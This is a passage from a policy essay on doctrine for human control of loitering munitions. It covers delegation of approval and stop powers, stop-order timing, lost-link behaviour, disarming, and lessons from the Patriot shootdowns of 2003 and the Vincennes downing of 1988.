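| Approve a substantial change | Mission commander's superior | To the mission commander, within bounds written before launch | Superior confirms by data link and by voice; if delegated, the commander's key and an operator's read-back | Old and new frameworks, reason, information available |
| Cancel the mission | Mission commander or her superior | To a named deputy | Personal login; both operators read the order back | Time, reason, units told |
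| Deactivate a munition | Either operator may disarm; mission commander may order destruction | To operators, if a munition is out of control | Coded command from a crew console; no second person | Time, position, where it fell |
| Raise the mode | Mission commander, up to Veto; her superior for No-link, before launch | To a named deputy, for Approve only | Commander's key and an operator's read-back; for No-link, the superior also confirms by two channels | Old and new modes, reason, expiry |
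| Let one munition task another | Mission commander, for tasks inside the framework; her superior, for any others | None | Commander's key to enable it; confirmation by two channels for tasks outside the framework | Sender, receiver and target for each task |

In the French military glossary that the ethics committee cites, delegating means assigning "a clearly determined part" of a commander's authority to a lower commander. "You may add the 2 km strip to the east until minute 30, in Approve mode" meets that definition, but "Use your judgement about the box" does not. The recipient should not be able to pass the power on, because an operator could then end up approving her own request.

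Authentication combines an automatic check and a human check, which a doctrine should keep separate. In the automatic check, the munition accepts only commands carrying a code that the unit's own consoles can produce. This takes the crew no time and should apply to every order. In the human check, a second person or a second channel confirms the order. This takes time but guards against a stolen console or a mistyped coordinate. The committee lists two-way confirmation as one means of taking control of a weapon but does not specify which orders need it. The doctrine should reserve it for orders that extend what the munitions may do, since an operator who sees a bus beside the target cannot wait for confirmation before calling off the attack.

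Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, calls a blanket policy of real-time supervision with the ability to deactivate "neither realistic nor desirable". He gives the example of a dispenser that releases 40 small anti-armour munitions, each of which picks a vehicle and strikes within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators, and a commander denied the weapon might use unguided bombs and harm more civilians. He is right about those 40 munitions, for which the last useful human decision comes before release. But the 12 loitering munitions circle for up to half an hour, which leaves plenty of time to disarm one before it dives, though perhaps not after.

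A physical or digital lock should keep operators from raising the mode on their own. ICRC's *Loitering munitions* (2023) reports that most makers of these weapons say a human operator controls the release of force, but that some also allude to a possible ability to attack without one. If that ability is in the software, an operator can probably find it. The lock should therefore open only with the commander's key, but any operator should be able to lower the mode at once.

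When one munition tasks another, the human approval may no longer be valid. Suppose an operator approves munition 4's dive on a tank, but its motor fails and it passes the target to munition 7, which arrives 90 seconds later. The task is still inside the framework because the tank, the box and the mode are the same, but the operator approved an attack on the scene she saw, and a family may have walked into it since. In Approve mode, munition 7 should therefore have to request new approval before it attacks.

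### May the weapon abort by itself?

Under guideline 5, only the chain of command may cancel a mission. A munition that breaks off its own dive does not appear to violate this rule, because it ends only an engagement, which is one munition's attack on one target. The mission is the whole task, including its purpose, its box and all 12 munitions.

The committee evidently meant to allow machines to stop on their own in some cases, because it lists self-destruction after a loss of communication among the ways to keep control. The American directive also allows this, because it requires a weapon to stop or request human input if it cannot finish an attack as intended. That rule was already in the version Cherry and Johnson quote.

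A munition may end its own engagement on grounds fixed before launch, such as losing sight of the target vehicle. It must report this and go back to circling. Attacking another vehicle would be a new engagement, subject to all the rules of the current mode. The legal duties still fall on people, so an operator who sees a bus has to act even if the munition's sensors have not detected it.

The operator must also be able to act without permission, because the duty to suspend an unlawful attack applies even when the commander is unavailable. The mode table lets an operator call off the whole search as well as a single dive. To fit guideline 5, an order to call off the search should suspend it, so that all the munitions stop attacking and circle while the mission commander decides whether to resume or cancel. If the commander doesn't reply, the suspension stands.

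The decision to cancel is reserved to the commander because cancelling can also do harm. An infantry platoon may be crossing open ground on the assumption that the munitions are overhead. An operator looking at one vehicle may not know that, but the commander should, and she can warn the platoon.

Individual aborts can together end a mission that nobody decided to cancel, for example when fog comes in and every munition breaks off for lack of contrast. The software should alert the mission commander after, say, three aborts for the same reason. She can then wait, cancel, or send the munitions to a clearer part of the box. She cannot order them to ignore the fog, because attacking in untested conditions would be a new field of employment.

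### Many may stop, few may start

These rules deliberately let three people stop an attack but only one or two extend the mission. A needless stop usually wastes an opportunity, while a wrong attack may kill people and nobody can reverse it. Giving more people the power to stop an attack also makes it more likely that one of them will notice a problem.

That benefit runs out sooner than one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person watching has a 70% chance of noticing a bus beside the target, and a 5% chance of stopping a sound attack by mistake. If they judge independently:

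| People who may stop the attack | Chance that somebody notices the bus | Chance of a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40.1% |

Three people catch most of what a single watcher misses. Expanding the group from three to ten raises the share of problems caught by less than 3 percentage points and nearly triples the needless stops. The figures also overstate the benefit of large groups, because ten people who can all press the stop button may each assume that somebody else is watching. "Many" should mean only those who are actually watching, here the two operators and the mission commander.

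Needless stops can get soldiers killed. If the munitions are protecting a platoon under attack, suspending all 12 because of one doubtful vehicle may leave the platoon exposed. For such missions, the framework could let operators stop single dives freely but let only the mission commander suspend all 12. The commander would have to stay within reach of the operators throughout.

An enemy could also trigger a stop. Capturing a console or forging a command could ground the whole flight, and an enemy who learns that the weapons halt attacks when a bus is present may park buses beside its tanks. Codes and quick revocation of lost consoles help against false commands. The use of buses has no technical remedy, because if people are aboard, the law may well require the stop. A forged order to attack would be much worse than a forged stop. The French committee warns that attackers could take control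 of a weapon and change its targeting functions, and that a lack of ultimate human control over opening fire could make this easier. This is a good reason to put the slow human checks on orders that start or extend attacks.

Letting many people stop an attack does not remove the need to restrict who can start one. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) reports that most participants in the international debate want human control to mean more than the ability to abort an attack at the last moment. A force that let munitions extend their own operating area, and relied on three people who could stop them, would offer little more than that.

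### How far down to delegate

Senior officers have good reasons to keep these powers, because they know about neighbouring units and answer for the political consequences of a bad strike. The French Defense Ethics Committee expects higher levels of command to want more control over autonomous weapons because the technology is complex. It nevertheless upholds subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest suitable level, and leaves the command to set the degree of control for each weapon and context. In the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' later *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, the same committee adds that people who decide at lower levels must report their decisions to the higher authority.

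The case for delegating further rests on commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose that lets subordinates act without further orders when plans fail. Cherry and Johnson compare an autonomous system to a Marine platoon, which can choose how to carry out a mission but must stay within orders, law and rules of engagement. The comparison explains how a system can be kept within limits, but it is less well suited to explaining how a system would follow the commander's purpose. A platoon leader who understands why her superior wants a column destroyed can judge whether chasing it still serves that aim. A munition cannot make that judgment because it has only the coordinates.

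The main reason not to let operators move the box is that they know what the commander wants but not why the box ends where it does. The eastern edge may be arbitrary, or there may be a friendly patrol behind it. Writing the reason for each edge into the framework would take the staff a few minutes and make delegation much safer. Operators could then move an edge marked "limit of this morning's reconnaissance" when new pictures arrive, but not one marked "refugee route".

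Each power should generally go to the lowest-ranking person who has the information to use it well. The operator watching the vehicle should decide on a single dive. Changes to the box should be decided by whoever knows what lies outside it, normally the superior, or the mission commander if he has briefed her and set bounds. Her reports then show him how she uses the delegated power. If she adds the same strip in nine missions out of ten, the strip is really part of the box, and he should assess it properly before launch.

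### The column leaves the box

At minute 25 of the invented mission, six armoured vehicles leave the box across its eastern edge at 40 km/h. The munitions are in Approve mode. An operator wants to move the box 2 km east without changing the target type, mode or finishing time.

If the box is a square, each side is about 4.5 km, so the move adds about 9 km² of new ground, or 45% of the moved box. The added area alone makes the change substantial, and the civilian risk is unknown. The operator can only request the move, and the mission commander can refuse it on her own authority, but only her superior can approve it unless he delegated that power before launch. Even Türkiye's permissive reading of the United Nations elements covers only parameters that a human has already authorised, and nobody has authorised the new ground. Work, who rejects mandatory supervision, also wants weapons to stay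 within authorised limits of space and time.

The superior needs to know:

- when somebody last observed the new ground, and whether they saw civilians there;
- whether the no-strike list covers it, and whether its terrain is in the annex;
- which friendly troops, aircraft and other missions are to the east;
- whether these are still the same six vehicles, and where they seem to be going;
- how many munitions are left, and how many attacks the cap still allows.

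He also needs to see the new box drawn on a map, because approving a row of coordinates is a poor check. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards from the coordinates the CIA provided. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* attributes the error partly to faulty maps and a review process that failed to catch it. People had approved that target, and the error was less than a quarter of the distance the operator now wants to move the box.

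The request will probably fail if the column keeps moving. With the 500-metre safety margin, the munitions can reach only 1.5 km beyond the old edge, and the vehicles cover that in 2 minutes 15 seconds. If the operator takes 20 seconds to draw the box, the commander 40 seconds to review it and the superior a minute to decide, 15 seconds remain, which is too short for the operator's 40-second check of even one vehicle. She would then want another 2 km, and the box would keep moving with the column. If the vehicles stop 1 km beyond the edge, there is time for the ordinary procedure.

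Delegation before launch helps somewhat. Suppose the superior had already studied the strip and allowed the mission commander to add it in Approve mode, provided that pictures less than 15 minutes old showed no civilians. The commander could then decide a minute after the column left, with 75 seconds remaining. One proper check would leave 35 seconds for the dive, so the unit might destroy one or two vehicles before the rest escaped.

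If nobody answers, the box stays where it is. The request lapses after two minutes because its information is soon out of date, and the crew may try the superior's named deputy in that time. Neither the operator nor the mission commander may treat silence as consent. The munitions keep searching the old box until minute 30 and then disarm. If the airspace is clear, the unit's unarmed reconnaissance drone can follow the column and pass its position to another unit that has authority to attack there. Under this rule, the column may still escape and shell somebody that evening. A superior who doesn't accept that risk has to decide before launch whether the munitions may attack in the eastern strip.

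## Making sure a stop order arrives in time

Either operator may call off a dive, but the stop order must reach the munition by the latest abort time, the last moment at which the order can still prevent a strike. The doctrine must therefore be based on an estimate of how long people have to act. It also needs a rule for what the munition does when no order can reach it.

### Counting the seconds

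Suppose, with invented numbers, that a munition dives almost vertically from 1,500 metres at 60 metres per second. The dive lasts 25 seconds, but the munition needs the last 200 metres to turn away, so a stop order must arrive during the first 1,300 metres, within 1,300 ÷ 60 = 21.7 seconds. The link takes half a second to bring the picture to the operator's screen and another half second to carry her order back. That leaves her about 20.7 seconds to notice a problem, judge it and press the button.

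The 200 metres depend on how fast the weapon reacts and how tightly it turns. A munition flying at speed *v* that can accelerate sideways at *a* turns in a circle of radius *v*²/*a*. At 60 metres per second and 30 metres per second squared, the radius is 120 metres, which is the height the munition loses while levelling out. It loses another 60 metres in the second its software and fins take to react, and the remaining 20 metres are a margin for trees and power lines. Because the radius grows with the square of the speed, a faster weapon must receive the order at a greater height, which it also reaches sooner.

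| Dive from 1,500 m | Height at which the order must arrive | Time left for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m/s, link delay of 1 s | 200 m | 20.7 s |
| 60 m/s, link delay of 3 s | 200 m | 18.7 s |
| 60 m/s, delay of 1 s, no link below 500 m | 500 m | 15.7 s |
| 120 m/s, link delay of 1 s | 620 m | 6.3 s |

Terrain can produce the third case without any enemy action. If a ridge 2 km from the crew's antenna rises 100 metres above it, it hides everything below 500 metres at a target 10 km away. The crew can work this out from a map before launch. Of the factors in the table, speed matters most. A slow dive gives the operator the most time, but also gives anyone shooting at the munition more time.

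All these figures assume that the reason to stop is visible when the dive begins. Suppose the operator takes 7 seconds to notice a bus and decide, and the link adds its 1 second. If the bus appears 3 seconds into the dive, the order arrives in time, at second 11, when the munition is still 840 metres up. If the bus appears at second 15, the order arrives at second 23, more than a second too late. The operator cannot respond in time to anything that comes into view in the last 11.3 seconds, during which a bus at 40 km/h covers about 126 metres and a car at 80 km/h covers twice as much. The check before the dive must therefore cover at least that much road on each side of the target, plus the danger radius of the explosion.

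The operator cannot postpone the check until the dive, because a proper check takes 40 seconds and the dive leaves her about 20. During the dive she can only look for changes.

### Several dives at once

If one operator watches four dives at once, she has about 5 seconds for each, less than the 7 she needs. The dives overlap when she holds back her approvals so that all four munitions strike together. She has a good tactical reason to do this, because the other vehicles will scatter after the first explosion. But by the time she finishes the fourth check, the first is two minutes old. If she instead released each munition right after checking its vehicle, she would watch only one dive at a time, because each would end before she finished the next check.

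In Approve mode, an unanswered proposal expires after 60 seconds, and an unused approval should too. The operator could then release two dives together but not three, because her third check would end 80 seconds after her first. With two dives, she has about 10 seconds for each, which is enough.

Veto mode needs a correction too. The doctrine allows each operator only one running warning at a time, but a second could start as soon as the first ends and the weapon begins its dive. The operator would spend the first 21 seconds of the second warning watching that dive, leaving 39 seconds for a check that takes 40. The software should delay each new warning until the previous dive is over.

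Below 200 metres the munition can no longer turn away, but it may still have time to disarm. If disarming takes 1 second, an order that arrives when the munition is 60 metres above the ground still prevents the explosion, giving the operator another 2.3 seconds. The disarmed munition is still dangerous. A 15 kg body at 60 metres per second has about as much energy as a small car at 25 km/h, and the inert bombs dropped over northern Iraq destroyed weapons without any explosive. The crew should have a single stop button that makes the munition turn away above 200 metres and disarm below, since nobody can be expected to choose between the two in the last seconds.

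### When a veto on each attack is impossible

A ship under attack has hardly any time to spare. In the earlier example, the ship detects a missile 5 km away, approaching at 300 metres per second. If the gun must open fire before the missile is within 2 km, the ship has 10 seconds to respond. If the radar needs 3 seconds to confirm the track, 7 remain, just enough for one human decision. If four missiles arrive together, the officer has less than 2 seconds for each, which is too little time to use her veto.

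The crew therefore has to exercise control earlier and in less detail. Officers decide when to switch the gun to automatic, which directions it may cover and what speed and height a track must have. During the attack they can still halt all firing, for instance if a friendly helicopter is returning.

The US Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A supervisor who stops a gun after one wrong burst could meet that standard. The standard is reasonable for a gun firing over open sea, but with munitions that dive into their targets, the first mistake may kill everyone on a bus.

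The department exempts operator-supervised weapons from its senior review if they defend people on a base or a vessel against time-critical or saturation attacks and select only equipment as targets. In 2023 it extended the exemption to weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The case for exempting these weapons is weaker, because a navy that loses an uncrewed boat loses only equipment, whereas sailors may die if the crew of a ship hesitates. None of the exemptions for autonomous weapons covers the 12 munitions, which search for vehicles and defend neither a base nor a vessel.

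The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations", according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV. An incoming missile determines how quickly a ship's gun must fire, but munitions over a road have no comparable deadline. Their dive takes 25 seconds however fast the software is, so a commander can speed up the strike only by shortening the search or the check.

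### What a munition does when contact fails

A stop order that nobody can transmit never arrives, and the munition then follows its lost-link behaviour. There are six main options.

| Behaviour | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the dive and climb | The attack stops even though no order can arrive | A jammer mounted on a tank protects the tank |
| Return to the launch site | The unit gets the munition back | An armed munition flies towards its own crew and may lead the enemy there |
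| Circle and wait | Contact may come back, and the crew keeps its options | The battery runs down while the crew's information goes out of date |
| Continue against an approved target | Jamming does not save the target | Nobody can stop the dive for a bus, and the tracker may jump to another vehicle |
| Continue searching | The mission goes on under jamming | If the munition may also attack, the jammer has in effect switched it to No-link mode |
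| Self-destruct | The enemy captures nothing, and no live munition is left behind | A short burst of interference can cost the unit all 12, and debris falls on whoever is below |

To return, a munition needs enough battery and a way to navigate. A 10 km flight at 100 km/h takes 6 minutes, so a munition without spare battery would have to give up the last 6 minutes of its search. Navigation may also be difficult, because an enemy who jams the control link may well be jamming satellite navigation too.

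All of these behaviours need a definition of a "lost" link, because radio links often drop out briefly. If the munition treats every half-second gap as a failure, it will abort valid attacks. If it waits 5 seconds, it will fall 300 metres before it reacts. With a 2-second delay it falls 120 metres, so it can still turn away if the link fails above 320 metres.

The drafter also has to decide what the munition does if it loses the link during a dive. In the usual arrangement, it attacks unless it receives a stop order, so an enemy who blocks the link prevents anyone from stopping the attack. The alternative works like the pedal that halts a train when the driver lets go. The console sends a "continue" signal several times a second until somebody presses stop, and the munition breaks off once the signal has been missing for 2 seconds. This is safer for bystanders, but it also lets a tank with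 a jammer end the attack by blocking the link.

In the invented doctrine, the munition's response to a lost link can depend on the mode. In Veto mode, nobody has approved the target, and the power to stop the munition is the only human control left over the dive. The munition should therefore abort if the link fails at any height from which it can still turn away. In Select and Approve, an operator has examined that vehicle less than two minutes earlier. The munition could reasonably continue if the link fails in the last 500 metres and the tracker has never lost the vehicle. If the link fails higher up, the munition should abort.

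"Approved target" has to mean one vehicle here. Just Security says that a swarm that searches for the scattered members of an approved tank formation would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the formation could be held accountable for an unlawful strike. Without a communications link, nobody could ask that commander whether a tank in the trees belonged to the formation.

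After aborting, each munition climbs to a different height to avoid colliding with the others and circles for up to 3 minutes. It may keep filming, since the pictures will be useful if contact returns, but all earlier approvals have lapsed and an operator has to look again. If contact does not return, the munition flies to empty ground that the crew picked before launch, and disarms.

### The American rules on time and contact

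Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area must stop or get further input from an operator. The Department of Defense wants testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way.

The first version of the directive, from 2012, was stricter in one way and looser in two. The Department of Defense wanted measures that would "ensure" this result, but it named only the timeframe and not the area. It also let the weapon "seek" an operator's input, where the 2023 text has "obtain". The difference matters under jamming, because a munition that requests input and receives no reply has sought it but not obtained it, so the 2023 wording doesn't allow it to continue.

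Loss of contact does not trigger this rule by itself, because a jammed munition may still be able to finish on time and inside the box. A drafter can make it a trigger by listing a working link among the operational constraints for every mode except No-link, with an exception for the last 500 metres of an approved dive.

The 2012 version also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting and engaging new targets if it lost communications. It could continue against a target that an authorised operator had already selected. The department left this clause out in 2023.

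The omission has a limited effect. In 2012 the clause was a condition for avoiding senior review, so officials could still approve a weapon that did not meet it. Under the 2023 text, a weapon intended to choose its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so it also needs senior review unless another exemption applies. But engineers no longer have an explicit instruction to design for a lost link, and a jammed munition that picks its own target because of a software fault officially has no such mode. It would be sensible to copy the old clause into the doctrine for the 12 munitions.

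The Pentagon and Congress could both still change these rules. The Pentagon's update to the directive is overdue and does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), they would require human supervision, methods for intervention or termination, adequate monitoring data for the people in control, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The last requirement suits a crewed gun, whose crew can take over on the spot. Manual control of a munition 10 km away needs the same link whose failure caused the problem, so the munition has to be able to reach a safe state on its own.

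The bill may never become law. In July a motion to start debating it failed in the Senate, 50 votes to 46, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House has passed its own defence bill and committee staff are working on a compromise, but both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027.

### Jamming and the last 500 metres in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, armies are automating drones partly because they cannot rely on the link to the operator. Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Most of them depend on a continuous connection to an operator, which the paper calls their critical weakness. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the connection, the drone usually falls or drifts off course. Armies also have reason to automate because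 a single strike by a small piloted drone can take three to six people.

The most direct answer to jamming near the target is software that steers the end of the flight without a link. Mother Jones reports that by late 2026, many drones in the war had AI that takes over for the last 500 metres. In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators chose the final targets on their screens, while each drone could correct its course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets by camera, and detonate on impact.

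An operator can still recall a drone that is steering itself over the last 500 metres if the link works and the software accepts a stop order. But armies fit the software because they expect the link to fail there, and if it does, the latest abort time is the moment of handover. The third row of the table gives the figures for this case for the invented munition. The operator has 15.7 seconds instead of 20.7, and nobody can stop the final 8.3 seconds of flight. Before the dive, she must check about 181 metres of road on each side instead of 126.

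If the enemy jams the link, the attacker's last chance to spare a bus comes earlier, but the attacker still has a duty to take precautions. A commander who knows that the link will fail at 500 metres can foresee that nobody will be able to stop the munition after that, and has to decide before the dive whether the road is quiet enough. A cable would keep recall possible because radio jamming doesn't affect it, but it limits range and can snag or break.

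Some weapons automate more than final guidance. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition. According to Just Security, it can operate where jamming blocks radio control and can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. If so, it would do under jamming what the 2012 American clause excluded for semi-autonomous weapons, and nobody could call it back.

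How well it works is uncertain. CSIS states that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later in the same paper it urges the United States to start experimenting because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" means less than "end-to-end". It is safer to base a doctrine on the narrower claim that target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine.

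An older case suggests how hard it is to establish afterwards what a weapon did without a link. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. For the 12 munitions, recovering an onboard record of when contact failed and which vehicle an operator had last approved would settle such a dispute. A munition that explodes destroys its record, so it should transmit the approval and the start of the dive while it still has a link.

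A commander whose munitions keep aborting under jamming will probably ask to raise the height below which a munition may continue its dive without a link, first from 500 metres to 1,000 and then to the whole dive. At 1,000 metres the operator would have 7.3 seconds, barely enough time to react once. The height should therefore be in the annex of tested settings, and a commander who wants to raise it should have to show that her operators are checking a longer stretch of road.

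### Disarming, timers and self-destruction

After the crew calls off a dive, the munition is still in the air with its explosive, and they eventually have to deactivate it. An operator can disarm it by radio, a timer can disarm it without any contact, or the munition can destroy itself.

Disarming by radio is the least drastic method, and the crew may want to reverse it, for example if an operator disarms a munition because of a bus and the bus then drives away. Re-arming extends what the munition may do, so it should require the mission commander's key, as raising the mode does. Otherwise an enemy could re-arm a munition by forging a single command.

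A timer works under jamming, but it can run out during an attack. If the munitions disarm at minute 30, a dive that starts 10 seconds earlier leaves an unexploded munition beside the tank crew. The software should allow no dive in the last 25 seconds. The timer should also run on a circuit separate from the flight software, because a fault that freezes the software might otherwise freeze the timer too. If that circuit loses power, the munition should be left disarmed.

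Self-destruction leaves the enemy nothing to study or reuse, but it is the worst choice over a village, where a munition that disarmed and glided to a field would do less harm. The crew should mark in advance where a munition may destroy itself, and the munition should disarm anywhere else. An operator who orders self-destruction manually must first check what is below the munition.

States have already agreed on figures for weapons that must switch themselves off. The mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as amended in 1996, distinguishes self-destruction, in which an automatic device destroys the munition, from self-deactivation, in which the munition becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30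 days. A back-up must then deactivate the rest, so that no more than one in a thousand activated mines still works after 120 days.

If exactly 10% of the mines survive the first mechanism, the back-up can fail in no more than 1% of those cases to keep the overall rate to one in a thousand. Two mechanisms can achieve this without either being nearly perfect, provided that the same fault doesn't disable both. A battery that runs down is a good back-up because a crash that breaks the timer or detonator won't stop the battery from draining, even if it is damaged too.

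If all 12 munitions find nothing and come down at the end of the mission, a 10% failure rate would leave an average of 1.2 live munitions in the box each time. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, the average would be 0.012, or one live munition about every 83 missions. For a unit that flies daily, that is one every 12 weeks.

The protocol is a precedent for these munitions but does not cover them, because it defines a mine as something placed on or near the ground and set off by a person or vehicle. Its periods are also far too long. Thirty days may suit a minefield, but a commander who checked a road for a 30-minute mission does not know who will use it next week. For anti-vehicle mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible" and gives no failure rate. A government could cite that weaker rule because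 these munitions target vehicles, but the rule was a compromise over mines that armies wanted to keep in place for a long time, and nobody wants a loitering munition to remain live after its flight.

Deactivating a munition does not protect its target if software can assign the same target to another munition. CSIS describes programs that assign tasks across hundreds or thousands of drones at once. If an operator stops munition 4 because she has seen an ambulance emblem, such a program may still list the vehicle as a tank that nobody has attacked and send munition 7. The stop order should therefore stop the munition and also bar attacks on the vehicle until an operator clears it. The order must also reach the program that assigns targets, which may be running at another headquarters.

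At the end of the mission, the crew has to record whether each of the 12 munitions exploded, disarmed, destroyed itself or went missing. The mine protocol requires armies to record the number, type and estimated location of the mines they scatter, the time of laying and the self-destruction period. The same details would be enough for a missing munition. Before launching another flight, the unit should give them to whoever clears explosives in the area.

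## Whether operators use the powers they hold

An operator with 20 seconds to call off a weapon's dive has to notice that something is wrong and trust her own judgement over the machine's output. The best evidence on whether people do this comes from air defence, where crews have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser misread accurate information from its combat system, and in 2003 Patriot crews in Iraq trusted information that was wrong.

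### A Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery shot it down, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, gives the sequence:

1. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.
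2. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them.
3. Their equipment asked the aircraft for its electronic identification code and received no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit.
4. The crew fired in self-defence.

The ministry puts the time available for the decision at about one minute. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns, puts it at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Only the ministry's estimate leaves time for a 40-second check, though the two estimates may start from different moments. Either way, the British inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting might have saved it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to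 react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The battery's mode is not entirely clear. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the operating protocol in the war "largely automatic", while the British summary describes a crew that decided to launch. The same summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", but the word there refers to the crew being cut off. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They couldn't see the wider air picture and had not loaded one of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used. People usually need information that a machine has not already used before they have good reason to overrule it, and this crew had very little.

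US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also found that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules among the causes.

### An F/A-18 near Karbala

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic. The system would still select targets, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

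On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the command centre designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was the target. Central Command found that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In Hawley's account, the officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

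The accounts differ on two points. Central Command found that the crews had mistaken the jet for a missile. According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false track, and the interceptor homed in on the jet because it found no missile there. The Post also reports that the command centre ordered the launch outright. An unofficial copy of an NBC story, NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, quotes the investigation as finding that the centre violated procedures by ordering the battery "to launch status". If the quotation is accurate, it fits Hawley's version better.

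In Hawley's account, this was a confusion of modes like the one in the hypothetical handover, but here the commanders caused it by adding a safeguard that changed what "ready" meant.

The shootdown also shows why giving several people the power to stop an attack may protect less than their number suggests. The invented figure of 97.3% for three watchers assumed that they judge independently. If all three rely on the same faulty track, the figure falls towards the 70% for one.

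### Why the crews trusted the system, and what changed

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period, according to the Defense Science Board, so there was one shootdown for every 20,500 sorties. A crew could therefore watch the system for weeks without seeing a serious mistake, even though each time the system fired there was nearly a one in five chance that the target was friendly.

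The Army had encouraged this trust. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) cites an Army briefing acknowledging that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley reports that operational tests had already exposed classification errors, but that this information did not reach crew training or procedures. Units also put inexperienced people in key positions, and training consisted largely of what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills". Hawley had warned about much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

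The Air Force made the most drastic change. After the second shootdown, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that war. This prevented further mistakes, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a procedure, so the restriction in effect removed Patriot from combat. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

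The Army made more moderate changes. It increased oversight of the firing decision, added incidents like those of 2003 to training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. In 2006 it also tested new software and a coordination centre meant to give Patriot units a better picture of the airspace. According to Hawley, shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" during that test. In 2017 he was still reporting such incidents in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

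These tests are stronger evidence than the two wartime cases, because they involved Army crews on the real system after everyone knew what had gone wrong. But they don't show that the problem can't be solved, since the crews in the 2006 test had not met their training objectives and the Army never lengthened training substantially.

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The case is a reason not to assume that more human control would have prevented such accidents.

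In the first official account, Admiral William Crowe described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Leaked findings reported in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* partly explain the discrepancy. Under the pressure of combat, sailors misread the radar data and passed faulty information to the captain, who ordered the launch.

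Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, go further and say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected the identification. They treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Press accounts of the inquiry support the narrower claim that the system supplied correct flight data and people misread it. Misreading a display calls for a different remedy from distrusting it, because training people to trust the machine would not help a sailor who thinks it shows the aircraft diving.

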